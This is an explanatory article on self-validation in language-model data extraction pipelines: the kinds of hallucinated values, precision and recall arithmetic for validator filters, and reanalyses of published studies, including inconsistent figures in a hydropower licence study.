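# Why language models fail to catch their own hallucinated extractions

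## How extraction pipelines check themselves

Structured data extraction is the task of filling a fixed set of fields with values from a document. For example, a hospital might extract the diagnoses from each clinical note, or a car-parts supplier might extract the manufacturer and the defect from each recall notice. The task is much older than language models. In 1993, the organisers of the Fifth Message Understanding Conference scored systems that filled templates about business joint ventures from running text. Such systems needed hand-written rules or a model trained for that one task. With a language model, the user can describe each field in plain English, as Megahed, Chen and colleagues explain in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026).

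Language models sometimes return a *hallucinated value*, one that the document does not support. Many pipelines therefore add a second model call, the *validator* (also called a verifier, critic or judge), to check the values produced by the first, the *extractor*. The validator receives the document and the extracted values, and accepts or rejects each value. Using the same model for both calls is *self-validation*. It is inexpensive and needs no labelled data, but it often lets plausible wrong values through.

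### From document to verdict

In an invented example, a hydroelectric dam's licence requires the operator to leave a minimum flow of 150 cubic feet per second in the river and gives the turbine capacity as 1,200 cubic feet per second. It doesn't give the river's mean annual flow. Someone compiling a database of dams wants all three figures. The extractor correctly returns 150 for the minimum flow and 1,200 for the turbine capacity, but it also returns 1,200 for the mean annual flow. That last value is wrong, but it has the right unit, is believable for such a river, and can be found by searching the licence for "1,200".

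A pipeline usually begins by cutting the document into chunks. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) cuts real American licences into overlapping chunks of 1,000 words to extract fields such as minimum flow and mean annual flow. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) gives the extractor whole papers about the chemical recycling of PET plastic, divided into chunks of about ten sentences. Each chunk has an identifier, so the extractor can cite the chunks behind every record.

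The pipeline sends the extractor the text, a prompt and a *schema*, which lists each field's name, data type and short description. For the dam, one entry might be "mean annual flow; number; average flow of the river over a year, in cubic feet per second". The extractor returns a machine-readable record, usually in JSON, with a value for each field.

Model providers can now guarantee the form of that record. In OpenAI's version, described in its guide *Structured Outputs*, developers must mark every field as required and give any field that may be empty a type such as "number or null". If the developer writes only "number" for the mean annual flow, the extractor has to put a number there, even though the licence gives none. OpenAI also warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, which can produce hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it.

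A well-formed record can still contain many errors. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models filled schemas from PDF files. In one subject area, 90% of the outputs were valid, but the pass rate for their content was 12.5%. Models do far better on simple fields. When Megahed and colleagues had two small models extract the manufacturer, vehicle models and model years from 30 recall notices, human reviewers gave the top mark in 98.6% of 720 ratings.

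The pipeline then runs a validation prompt, which contains the source text, the extracted record and an instruction to decide whether the text supports each value. For the dam, the validator checks whether the licence supports 1,200 cubic feet per second as the mean annual flow. If the validator accepts the number, the pipeline adds it to the database. If the validator rejects it, the pipeline may blank the field, try a correction or pass the case to a person.

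In the chemistry pipeline of bin Javaid and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna extracts the records and a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges them, so this is not self-validation. The judge checks each record field by field and must write two to five sentences of evidence, with chunk identifiers, before giving a verdict on the record. It proposes a replacement for any value it finds unsupported. Of 3,942 records, it accepted 67.5% as written, rejected 30.5% with a correction and rejected 2% outright. Bin Javaid and colleagues point out that the audit covers accuracy but not completeness, because the judge only examines records that the extractor produced. It therefore cannot detect experiments that the extractor missed.

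### Three kinds of wrong value

An extractor can return a value that appears nowhere in the document, belongs to another field, or was wrongly inferred or converted.

If the extractor had returned 830 as the mean annual flow, the value would be a fabrication, because that number appears nowhere in the licence. Thorne, Shepherd and Maynard (2026), in *Demystifying Funding*, found many fabricated values when they extracted award sizes, funding totals and project durations from British research-funding notices. Their best configuration made 60 errors on 489 questions about 101 notices, and 30 of those errors were plausible-looking values that the notice did not support. Three of the 30 came from the notice's metadata table, one came from an unrelated passage, and the other 26 had no source. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) lists 265 errors in which the extracted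 material or value is absent from the source paper.

The 1,200 in the dam example is a real number in the wrong field. Thorne and colleagues put 17 of their 60 errors in this class. In nine cases the model mixed up the maximum and minimum duration of a project, and in four it gave the whole budget of a funding call as the largest single award. That last mistake is easy to make because some notices invite applications for a share of "up to" the total. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of crystal measurements built from published papers. In a diagnostic pass over one run, nearly half of the false positives were the right number in the wrong field. One supposed coefficient of 110 for cadmium telluride was the label of a crystal direction, ⟨110⟩. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for models that process visual documents such as forms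 and receipts, also has an error class for values that the model locates but assigns to the wrong field.

An extractor can also start from real information and derive the wrong value. If the dam database uses metric units, 150 cubic feet per second should become about 4.2 cubic metres per second, and 42 would be a conversion error. Manoj and colleagues found that their first pipeline had changed unit labels without converting the numbers. A later version turned "below 50 K" into exactly 50 K. In the chemistry dataset, most of the judge's corrections were to masses, with 508 corrections for the catalyst and 327 for the solvent. Papers tend to give an absolute mass once, in the methods, and then vary it as a ratio in a table, so the extractor has to calculate the other masses. Extractors can also make unsupported inferences that involve no arithmetic. Megahed and colleagues describe a maintenance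 report that records an overheated motor but no cause. The extractor should return "unknown" as the root cause, because a cooling failure, however likely, would be a guess.

The mix of errors depends heavily on the material. Manoj and colleagues had no confirmed case of outright fabrication in their own database, while Thorne and colleagues classified half of their errors as fabrication. The boundaries between error types are also unclear. A correctly calculated mass may appear nowhere in the paper, and the dam's false mean annual flow appears in the licence, so searching the text for a number does not reliably show whether it is correct.

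### Blank fields

The correct answer for the dam's mean annual flow is *null*, an explicit answer that the document gives no value for the field. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish null from a field that is missing from the output, which may only mean that the output was cut off.

The extractor can make two opposite mistakes. If it returns null for the minimum flow, although the licence sets it at 150, it has omitted a value that exists. If it returns 1,200 for the mean annual flow, it has filled a field that should be blank. Ferguson and colleagues separate these mistakes because they carry different risks downstream. Omission loses true information, while filling a blank introduces false information. A gap in a database is easy to see and count, but a false 1,200 looks like the true values around it.

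Manoj and colleagues apply the rule in their paper's title to their own pipeline, and one of their results explains why. In a benchmark with known correct values, errors made up 89% of the twenty largest values in the uncleaned data. A search for the best material picks the largest values first, so it would have picked mostly errors. If the extractor had only left out a true value, that omission could not have filled the top results with false ones.

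Filling in blank fields was also by far the most common mistake in the funding notices. Of the 60 errors that Thorne and colleagues sorted, 47 were values given where the answer was null, nine were wrong values for fields that had one, and four were omissions. Some of that imbalance may come from how often the notices left a field out.

People do not always agree on when null is right. One recall notice in the test by Megahed and colleagues named the brands Peterbilt and Kenworth but referred readers elsewhere for the list of models. A language model left the "vehicle models" field empty. Three reviewers marked the blank incorrect, and the fourth marked it mostly correct. Megahed and colleagues thought it was defensible.

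### Scoring the extractor and the validator

*Precision* is the share of returned values that are correct. *Recall* is the share of values present in the document that the extractor correctly returned. In the dam example, the extractor returned three values, two of them correct, so precision is 2/3. The licence contains only two of the three values wanted, and the extractor returned both correctly, so recall is 2/2, or 1.0. If the extractor had returned null for the mean annual flow instead of the false 1,200, precision would have risen to 1.0 and recall would have stayed at 1.0.

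These measures come from document search, and Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, set out the version for filling fields. They compare each field with a human answer key. A filled field may be correct, partly correct or incorrect; it is *spurious* if the key is blank, and a field is *missing* if the key has a value and the system gave none. Leaving aside partly correct answers, which earn half a point, the two measures are:

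- precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + spurious)
- recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + missing)

A field that is blank in both the key and the output counts in neither formula. Chinchor and Sundheim excluded these fields deliberately. Immature systems often left most fields blank because they could not fill them, so crediting every matching blank would have inflated their scores. Counting the blanks as correct in the main error measure would have changed the rankings of all 17 systems on one of the previous year's test sets. Under this rule, an extractor that correctly returns a null avoids a penalty but earns no direct credit.

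The validator needs its own score because it makes a separate decision. It accepts or rejects each value, and the value is either correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Validator accepts | Validator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct value** (minimum flow, 150) | Correct accepted: a true value enters the database | Correct rejected: the database loses a true value |
| **Wrong value** (mean annual flow, 1,200) | Wrong accepted: a false value enters the database, now with approval | Wrong rejected: the field can go back to null |

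Rejections of correct values are fairly easy to find, since someone can review everything that was rejected. When bin Javaid and colleagues reviewed 120 of their judge's proposed corrections, 59 fixed a real error, 57 replaced one acceptable entry with another, and 4 were wrong.

Accepted errors are harder to find because nothing distinguishes them from correct values. Somebody has to check accepted values against the source. When bin Javaid and colleagues did this for 49 records that both the judge and a string-matching program had accepted, they found every one correct. This is encouraging, but zero errors in 49 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The string-matching program also relied on a hand-made answer key, which a pipeline does not have for new documents.

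### The premise of self-validation

Asking a model to check its own answer only makes sense if checking is easier than answering. Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023) stated this premise early and explicitly for extraction in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, arguing that verifying an answer is often much easier than generating one. They used "self-verification" to mean calling the same model several times to check its output and tie each element of the output to evidence.

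Gero and colleagues' pipeline had four steps, which they illustrated with a toy example. The first model call extracts diagnoses from a clinical note and finds only hypertension. The second looks for omissions and adds liver fibrosis and a mass on the right adrenal gland. The third finds a quotation for each diagnosis, and the quotation for liver fibrosis shows that the doctors had ruled it out. The fourth uses the quotations to prune the list and removes liver fibrosis. Gero and colleagues reported better accuracy with the extra calls, and Yoon and colleagues started from much the same principle two years later.

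The premise is based on the idea that a model may do a single narrow step more accurately than the whole task. An extractor has to search a long text for many fields at once and choose among competing numbers. A validator starts with one field and one candidate value. In the dam example, it only has to find the 1,200 and notice that the words beside it are "turbine capacity". This advantage is smaller when the candidate is fabricated, such as 830. The validator then has no passage to look up, and it has to search the same text as the extractor to be sure that the licence gives no mean annual flow.

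## What a filter can do to the data

A validator that only accepts or rejects values is a filter. It can remove values from the dam database, but it cannot add missing values or correct wrong ones. Even if checking is easier than extracting, the benefit depends on two rates. The *true acceptance rate*, t, is the share of correct values that the validator accepts. The *false acceptance rate*, f, is the share of wrong values that it accepts. Together with the extractor's precision, p, these rates determine the precision of the filtered data.

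### The arithmetic

Suppose an extractor returns N values from a stack of dam licences. Np of them are correct and N(1 − p) are wrong. The validator accepts a share t of the correct values and a share f of the wrong ones, so Npt correct values and N(1 − p)f wrong values enter the database. Precision is the correct share of that total, and N cancels out:

- precision after filtering = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

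If the extractor found a share R of the values in the documents, the validator passes on a share t of those:

- recall after filtering = Rt

Since t is at most 1, a filter can't raise recall. A validator that accepts everything leaves recall unchanged, so a perfect recall score, like those in the hydropower study by Yoon and colleagues, is no evidence that a validator caught anything.

Filtering can raise or lower precision. Precision rises only if t is greater than pt + (1 − p)f, the share of all values that the validator accepts. Subtracting pt from both sides gives (1 − p)t > (1 − p)f, so if the data contain any errors, the filter improves precision only when t exceeds f. Strictness alone does not ensure this. A validator that rejected half of all values by coin toss would have t = f = 0.5, and it would discard half of the true values without improving precision.

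The filter's effect is simpler to see in the ratio of correct to wrong values, which it multiplies by t/f. If 1,000 extracted values have a precision of 0.80, there are four correct values for every wrong one. With t = 0.98, the validator accepts 784 of the 800 correct values and rejects the other 16. The new ratio then depends on how many of the 200 wrong values it accepts.

| False acceptance rate (f) | Wrong values accepted | Values in the database | Precision |
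|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 196 | 980 | 80.0% |
| 0.70 | 140 | 924 | 84.8% |
| 0.40 | 80 | 864 | 90.7% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 804 | 97.5% |

At f = 0.70, the validator accepts 98% of the correct values but leaves 140 errors in the database, each marked as validated. Accepting every correct value (t = 1) at the same f would barely help, since precision would still be only 85.1%. From this starting point, the validator would need an f of about 0.21 or lower to reach 95% precision, and about 0.04 or lower to reach 99%.

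The same weak validator would seem much better if it were paired with a better extractor. If p were 0.95, the filtered data would be 96.4% correct, but the validator would have added only 1.4 percentage points. The precision of a finished dataset is therefore weak evidence of how good its validator is, unless the precision before filtering is also known.

### Working backwards from published scores

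Few papers report t and f. Many do report precision and recall with and without a check, and it is possible to run the formulas backwards from those scores. With p′ and R′ for precision and recall after the check:

- t = R′ / R
- f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − p′)/p′

Gero and colleagues tested their four-step clinical pipeline with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks: naming the treatment groups in 100 clinical trial abstracts, listing medications and their status in 105 snippets of clinical notes, and assigning standard diagnosis and procedure codes (ICD codes) to two sets of 250 hospital records. Their main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The extra steps raised F1 by an average of 0.056 across models and tasks.

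The gains behind that average varied widely. GPT-4 gained more than 0.3 on medication status, while GPT-3.5 gained 0.004 on one set of codes. The average gain across the fifteen comparisons in the main results table, which leaves out medication status, was about 0.035.

The F1 gain also combines the effects of two steps. The omission step adds values, so it can raise recall. Only the pruning step is a filter. Gero and colleagues isolated its effect with an ablation, an experiment that switches individual steps on and off. For medication names, pruning raised precision from 0.929 to 0.949 and lowered recall from 0.928 to 0.916. These figures imply that the model kept about 99% of the correct names (t = 0.916/0.928) and about 69% of the wrong ones (f).

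Pruning did even less for ICD-10 codes, raising precision from 0.544 to 0.557. The model kept about 96% of the wrong codes. The codes do not appear in the notes, so a quotation can confirm a diagnosis without confirming its code. Most of the F1 gain came from the omission step, which on its own raised F1 from 0.487 to 0.517.

Pruning removed more errors when it followed the omission step. For every 100 medication names in the notes, the first extraction produced about seven wrong names. The omission step added about two correct names and six more wrong ones. Pruning then cut the roughly thirteen wrong names to about six, an f of roughly 45%. Pruning the original list alone had only cut the seven wrong names to five. The most likely explanation is that the model mostly removed the wrong names it had just added and kept most of the mistakes from the first extraction.

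These rates are all estimates, because the published scores are macro-averages (averages of separate scores), while the formulas assume that all values are pooled. The ICD-10 figures don't fit the formulas exactly, since recall rose slightly after pruning, from 0.448 to 0.451, and a pure filter cannot raise recall. Gero and colleagues also scored by exact string match, so an acceptable abbreviation could count as an error even if a validator correctly accepted it.

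Some published scores are too coarse to recover either rate. *Scientific knowledge graph and ontology generation using open large language models*, from 2026, reports that verification raised the F1 of a vocabulary extractor from 0.50 to 0.55 on exact matches, and from 0.77 to 0.79 when partial matches counted. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, from the same year, gives accuracy and F1 at each stage of extraction from emergency stroke records. Accuracy was 64.9% for the first output, 74.8% after rule checks and 86.0% after a validation step that retrieved supporting context, while F1 rose from 0.555 to 0.701 and then to 0.813. Accuracy and F1 each mix wrong values with missed ones, so without separate precision and recall they do not show how many errors each check let through.

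### Precision at the cost of recall

A validator can have a very low f and still be a poor choice for building a database. In *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026), Assi, Karabadji and colleagues tested a critic on 75 abstracts from BioRED, a benchmark of biomedical abstracts with human-labeled relations between genes, diseases, chemicals and other entities. They first gave the model the text and a list of entities, and prompted it to extract the relations between them. They then used a second prompt to check whether the text explicitly supported each relation, with instructions to look for negation, speculation and the wrong direction. They kept only the relations that the critic marked as correct.

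The paper gives the percentage of false positives that the critic removed, so f is the remainder. The change in precision then gives t.

| Model | Correct relations accepted (t) | Wrong relations accepted (f) | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 43% | 7% | 33.1% | 74.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, extended thinking | 56% | 35% | 55.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 67% | 54% | 43.3% | 48.6% |
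| Llama-3.2 | 88% | 59% | 13.0% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 89% | 38.3% | 39.9% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's critic has the most impressive precision in the table, 74.1%, but it left only 27 relations from 75 abstracts. Assi and colleagues call this precision competitive with supervised systems, which learn from hundreds of labelled documents. Before the critic, the model had returned about 47 correct and 95 wrong relations. The critic left 20 correct and 7 wrong. Recall was only 7.4% on the first pass, and multiplying by t lowers it to about 3%. By the same arithmetic, F1 fell by half, from 0.12 to about 0.06, while precision more than doubled.

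Gemini 3 Pro's critic, by contrast, accepted nearly everything, so precision rose by only 1.6 percentage points and the pipeline kept most of its recall, which had been the highest in the comparison. Assi and colleagues suggest that highly capable models may already produce near-optimal output on the first pass. That is hard to reconcile with a precision of 38.3%, at least if the benchmark's labels are right.

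Assi and colleagues checked the errors by hand and found that a major share were label mismatches. The model had found a real relation but described it in ordinary words such as "results in", where BioRED requires a fixed label such as "Positive_Correlation". The scoring counts such a relation as wrong, although a critic checking it against the text should accept it. Other "errors" were relations that follow from two statements in the text but are missing from the answer key. The 89% for Gemini 3 Pro therefore probably overstates how often its critic misread an abstract, and nobody can tell by how much without re-marking the relations.

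The Llama-3.2 row also needs a warning, because two of the paper's tables give different precision figures for the model. One gives 13.0% before the critic and 18.2% after it, while the other gives 18.2% before and 30.7% after. Both give a 40.8% cut in false positives. The formulas rule out the second pair of figures, which would require the critic to have accepted about 118% of the correct relations. The first pair gives 88% and also fits the reported recall.

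The paper's headline result, a 58.5% cut in false positives, comes from an earlier run of Llama-3.2 without a worked example in the prompt. The critic cut wrong relations from 1,089 to 452, but it also discarded about a third of the correct ones, so precision rose only from 5.0% to 7.9%. Adding one worked example to the extraction prompt raised precision more, to 13.0% before any filtering. With an extractor this inaccurate, most of the database is still wrong even after a useful filter is applied.

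### A filter that worked

*Extracting accurate materials data from research papers with conversational language models* (Polak and Morgan, 2024) describes ChatExtract, one of the clearest successes for a model checking its own extractions. The method collects a material, a value and a unit from scientific papers. The model first decides whether a sentence contains the property. If the sentence holds several values, the model puts them in a table and then answers yes-or-no questions about whether each entry is in the text. The questions are worded to suggest that the table may contain mistakes. The pipeline discards the data after a single "no".

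The main test concerned the bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. It is easy to confuse with other stiffness measures that have similar names and values and the same units. The test set had 100 sentences containing a total of 179 true data points, and 1,912 sentences that contained numbers but no bulk modulus.

The follow-up questions raised GPT-4's precision from 42.7% to 90.8% and lowered its recall from 98.9% to 87.7%. They removed roughly 220 of 238 wrong data points and about 20 of 177 correct ones, which corresponds to a t of about 89% and an f of about 7%. GPT-3.5's precision rose from 26.5% to 70.1%, with a t of about 84% and an f of about 13%.

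Almost all of that benefit came from sentences that had no bulk modulus to extract. In sentences with several values, GPT-4's precision was already 99.2% without the questions. Adding them raised precision to 100% but lowered recall from 98.4% to 82.7%. Because the questions worked very well on irrelevant sentences but did more harm than good on relevant ones, their average effect depended on the mix, and this test set had nineteen irrelevant sentences for every relevant one.

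Requiring several "yes" answers also helps to explain the low f. Suppose, for illustration, that a data point must pass three independent questions, and that 96% of correct and 41% of wrong data points pass each one. Then 88% of the correct ones and 7% of the wrong ones pass all three, which is close to GPT-4's results. Answers from the same model about the same sentence will not be independent, so each further question should add less than this calculation implies.

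Polak and Morgan also asked GPT-3.5 each question in a new conversation, so that its earlier answers were not in the prompt. Precision hardly changed, at 70.0%, but recall dropped from 65.4% to 54.7%. By the formulas, f fell only from about 13% to 11%, while t fell from about 84% to 70%. Polak and Morgan attribute the lower recall to the model rejecting too many correct data points, because without the conversation it had no information that the questions were related. In this case, hiding the extractor's history made the validator stricter but not much better at distinguishing correct data points from incorrect ones.

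### Acceptance rates in newer pipelines

Some recent papers report enough data to count the errors that the validator accepted. Kang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management*, extracted relations between lifestyle and disease from medical abstracts, such as "sugar increases the risk of metabolic syndrome". DeepSeek V3.2-Exp extracted the relations and a different model, GPT-5.2, checked them. On 200 abstracts that experts had annotated by hand, the extractor returned 557 correct and 74 wrong relations. The validator flagged 11 of the correct ones and 32 of the wrong ones.

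That gives a t of 98% and an f of 57%. About three in four of the validator's flags pointed to a real error, but 42 of the 74 errors passed.

*Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (Kou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests AutoDoc, a system in which GPT-4o checks its own extractions. AutoDoc collects facts about programming tools from posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. After each extraction, the model sees the post again and answers whether the fact can be extracted from it. In a test on ten tools, 92.3% of the statements in the finished documents were correct without this check and 96% with it. The average document shrank from 18.2 statements to 17.2. That is about 1.4 wrong statements per document without the check and 0.7 with it, so f was near 50% and t was again about 98%.

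The estimate is loose, because the model rewrites the accepted facts into a summary before anyone scores them. Kou and colleagues also found that most of the rejected material was true but absent from the post, so the filter removed many statements that the scoring would have counted as correct. Of the 38 errors left in the full set of documents, 19 had no source in any retrieved post. One was a delete() method for a Java list that has no such method. Kou and colleagues traced this kind of error to the summarising step, where the model filled thin sections from memory. The filter couldn't remove these errors because it ran before that step.

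The same arithmetic applies to validators that aren't language models. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to match malware reports to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. A fixed set of rules then checked each match for the evidence that the technique requires. From one report, for example, the model inferred that attackers had moved stolen data over an unusual protocol, although the report didn't name any protocol. The rules rejected the match.

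Across 55 reports, these rules removed 25 false positives and three true positives, so nearly nine out of ten rejections were right. But macro-averaged precision rose only from 0.366 to 0.384, and F1 from 0.306 to 0.310, because most of the 438 matches in the final output were wrong according to the answer key. If the reported recall of about 0.30 holds for the pooled data, the rules accepted about 98% of the correct matches and 92% of the wrong ones. As with BioRED, some of the "wrong" matches may be sound, because the catalogue's labels don't list every behaviour a report describes, as She and colleagues note.

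The worked example's value of 0.98 for t is therefore realistic. The checks in these three pipelines, like the pruning of medication names in 2023, rejected very few correct values and let through between half and nine tenths of the wrong ones.

### Checks that rewrite values

Many pipelines ask the validator, or the extractor on a second attempt, to fix a rejected value. The filter formulas then no longer apply, and recall can rise, but this can also replace correct values with wrong ones.

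Kang and colleagues' pipeline sent all 43 flagged relations back for correction, which repaired 29 of the 32 real errors but made all 11 correct relations wrong. Precision rose from 88.2% to 91.1% and recall from 90.0% to 92.9%. Deleting the flagged relations instead would have raised precision further, to 92.9%, but lowered recall to 88.2%. Rewriting was probably the better choice for a large collection of medical findings, but deletion would have been better for a database in which a false value does more harm than a missing one. Neither option affects the 42 errors that the validator accepted.

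The model damaged correct relations because the correction prompt specified what kind of error to fix and included no option to report that there was no error.

In *A Self-Refine-Enhanced LLM Framework for Structured Extraction of Quantitative Food Safety Information*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one model, Qwen-Plus, review and rewrite its own output for up to three rounds. The task was to extract limits and measurements from Chinese food standards and research papers, such as the maximum level of cadmium in scallops. Over four runs, precision rose from 0.827 to 0.869, while recall stayed at about 0.80. For 1,031 true values, that means about 125 wrong outputs instead of 173, so the self-check reduced the number of wrong outputs by less than 30%.

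On ten new documents, recall rose from 82.7% to 86.7%, and precision rose too. The reviewing prompt asked for missing values as well as wrong ones, so the model could add values it had overlooked. Zhao and colleagues also tested 30 passages that contained nothing to extract. The model returned something for 14 of them at first and for 8 after its review. In a smaller comparison, the extra rounds used almost five times as many output tokens as a single extraction and raised F1 from 85.2% to 86.6%.

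A looser instruction gave less consistent results. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 to extract data from sepsis trials, and in some runs told them to review their answers, find problems and improve them. For background details such as study design, the share of entries without errors rose by between one and four percentage points. For clinical outcomes such as deaths, Gemini 1.5 Pro's share rose from 27.8% to 63.0%, but the other two models did worse in the first session. ChatGPT-4o's outcome errors rose from 77 to 91 and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 31 to 47. In most of those errors, the model had left out a number that the trial report contained.

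## The hydropower licence study and its perfect recall scores

The hydropower study by Yoon and colleagues tests self-validation on seven models of very different sizes, at three levels of strictness. In 12 of the 21 runs with validation, recall rose to exactly 1.000, although a filter cannot raise recall. Yoon and colleagues read these perfect scores as a sign of failure, which they call "meta-hallucination". The term describes a real risk, but the study's figures contradict each other so often that they give little indication of its size.

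### The experiment

The team, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, picked two American hydropower licences from each year between 2014 and 2017 and cut the eight licences into 209 overlapping chunks. A model had to extract the same 17 fields from each chunk, including the dam's name and county, its minimum and mean annual flow, several reservoir levels, its generating capacity and any rules on stream temperature. Each licence made 26 chunks on average, and most of them would not mention a given field, such as generating capacity, so the correct answer was usually null.

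The models were all *open-weight*, so anyone can download and run them. They ranged from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. From smallest to largest, they were Qwen 0.6B, Llama 1B, Llama 3B, Qwen 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 32B and Llama 70B. A conventional program built from hand-written rules and the language-processing library spaCy served as a baseline.

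Yoon and colleagues tried four extraction prompts. In the single-step prompt, they asked for all 17 fields at once, with null for anything absent. In the two-step prompt, they first asked whether the chunk contained each piece of information, then requested values only where the model had answered "yes" or "maybe". The categorical prompt sorted the fields into six groups, such as flow and elevation. The chain-of-thought prompt gave the model six steps for reading the chunk before it extracted anything.

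Each model then validated its own single-step output. The lenient prompt told it to accept values that it could reasonably infer from the text. The moderate prompt allowed differences of format but required exact numbers. The stringent prompt demanded word-for-word support, so a rounded number or an abbreviated unit was enough for rejection. Yoon and colleagues set target rejection rates of 20–30% for the lenient prompt, 40–60% for the moderate one and 60–80% for the stringent one. These targets make little sense unless we know how many values are wrong, and in their discussion they concede that rejection rates need to be judged against the quality of the extraction.

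Another language model, GPT-4o mini, produced the answer key, and no human experts marked the results. Yoon and colleagues call the key a "bronze standard" because it may contain that model's errors and biases. GPT-4o mini at first rejected so many values that too few remained for a meaningful comparison, so they adjusted its instructions until the key contained enough. They argue that the key still allows a fair comparison between models, even if the absolute scores are off. That would be true if the key's errors affected all models equally, but a loosened key may favour the models that guess most freely.

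### Perfect recall after validation

The table compares each model's single-step output with the same output after stringent validation.

| Model | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after | Values rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.211 | 0.975 | 0.034 | 1.000 | 40.6% |
| Llama 1B | 0.189 | 0.987 | 0.040 | 1.000 | 84.1% |
| Llama 3B | 0.210 | 0.950 | 0.054 | 1.000 | 89.0% |
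| Qwen 14B | 0.629 | 0.490 | 0.471 | 1.000 | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.697 | 0.575 | 0.731 | 0.520 | 63.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.689 | 0.798 | 30.8% |
| Llama 70B | 0.586 | 0.875 | 0.691 | 0.862 | 7.5% |

The first four models also had a recall of 1.000 after lenient and moderate validation. The three smallest models had a precision between 0.034 and 0.071 across all three validation levels. Taken at face value, these scores mean that those pipelines found every true value in the licences but also returned 13 to 28 false values for each true one.

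Yoon and colleagues explain this as a bias shared by both steps. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a missing value leaves no distinctive pattern for it to detect. A small model asked for a missing mean annual flow therefore gives a plausible number instead of returning null. When the same model checks that number, it is again biased towards finding a value and poor at detecting that there is none, so it accepts the number. This second error is the "meta-hallucination". On their account, recall is perfect because the validator rarely rejects anything.

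Yoon and colleagues also point to two fields, mean annual flow and peak annual flow, on which every model had an F1 of 0.000. They conclude that the licences consistently lacked these figures and that the models invented them. The zeros don't show that the models invented anything. If the answer key has no value for a field, any value a model returns is wrong, and a single one makes F1 zero. A model that correctly leaves every such field blank has an undefined F1, which scoring programs often record as zero too. A count of how often each model returned null would have shown whether it invented values or correctly left the fields blank. *Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents* (Yoon, Ruggles and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a later experiment by much the same team. Only 53 of the 135 categories in that experiment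 occurred in the test licences, and each of the others contributed an F1 of zero "by definition".

### Why always saying yes gives perfect recall

The general idea behind the warning is sound and follows from the definitions of recall and precision. Extracting 17 fields from each of 209 chunks makes 3,553 questions. Suppose that 5%, about 178, have an answer in the chunk. An extractor that never returns null, and is right whenever the chunk contains an answer, gets all 178, so its recall is 1.0. It also returns 3,375 false values, so its precision is 178/3,553, or 5%.

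The same holds for any share of true cases, b. If a system says yes to all N cases, it has bN true positives, (1 − b)N false positives and no misses:

- recall = bN / bN = 1
- precision = bN / N = b

*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) treats a system that always says yes as one of two extremes. The other is a system that always says no, which gets every negative case right and every positive case wrong. If a system always says yes, its precision depends only on the documents. It would be 5% for these invented licences and 50% for a set in which half the questions had answers, although the system would be equally useless on both.

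F1 can even reward this behaviour. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier that cannot tell cases apart gets its best expected F1 by calling every case positive. If a share b of N cases are positive and the classifier picks c cases blindly, it can expect bc to be correct, which gives an F1 of 2bc/(bN + c). This increases with c, so F1 is highest when c = N, where it equals 2b/(1 + b). With b at 5%, that is about 0.095. The validated scores of the three smallest models are near this value, between 0.066 and 0.132.

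For a validator, however, the cases are the values it receives, and b is the extractor's precision. A validator that accepted every value from Qwen 0.6B would have left precision at 0.211 and recall at 0.975, so pure meta-hallucination would not have changed the scores. But the reported F1 fell from 0.348 to 0.066, so something else must have caused the drop.

### Testing the figures

A filter cannot raise recall, yet Qwen 14B's recall rose from 0.490 to 1.000. Before validation, the model returned about 0.78 values for every true value in the key. If the stringent check rejected 91.2% of them, recall could not have been higher than about 0.07, even if every remaining value was correct.

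The small models' precision is also impossible. Lenient validation rejected 1.6% of Qwen 0.6B's values. Even if every rejected value had been correct, 19.5 correct values would remain out of 98.4 per 100 original values, a precision of about 0.198, but the reported figure is 0.034. For Llama 3B, about 21% of the original values were correct, and the stringent validator kept only 11% of all values. It must have discarded nearly half of the correct ones, so its recall could not have been perfect.

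Dividing recall by precision gives the number of values returned for each true value in the key, because the count of correct values cancels out. A filter only removes values, so it cannot raise this ratio. Yet the ratio rose in all 12 runs with perfect recall, by a factor of between 2.7 and 6.4. For Qwen 0.6B, it went from 4.6 to 29.4 after the check.

The three largest models pass this basic test, since their output shrank, but it rarely shrank by the reported amount. Qwen 32B's reported rejection rate is 30.8% at every level of strictness, almost exactly the share of its values that were wrong. Rejecting those wrong values would have brought precision close to 1, but it stayed between 0.689 and 0.702, and the scores imply that only 2–7% of values disappeared. After moderate validation, Llama 70B's reported rejection rate is 3.2%, but the scores imply that it lost 39% of its values.

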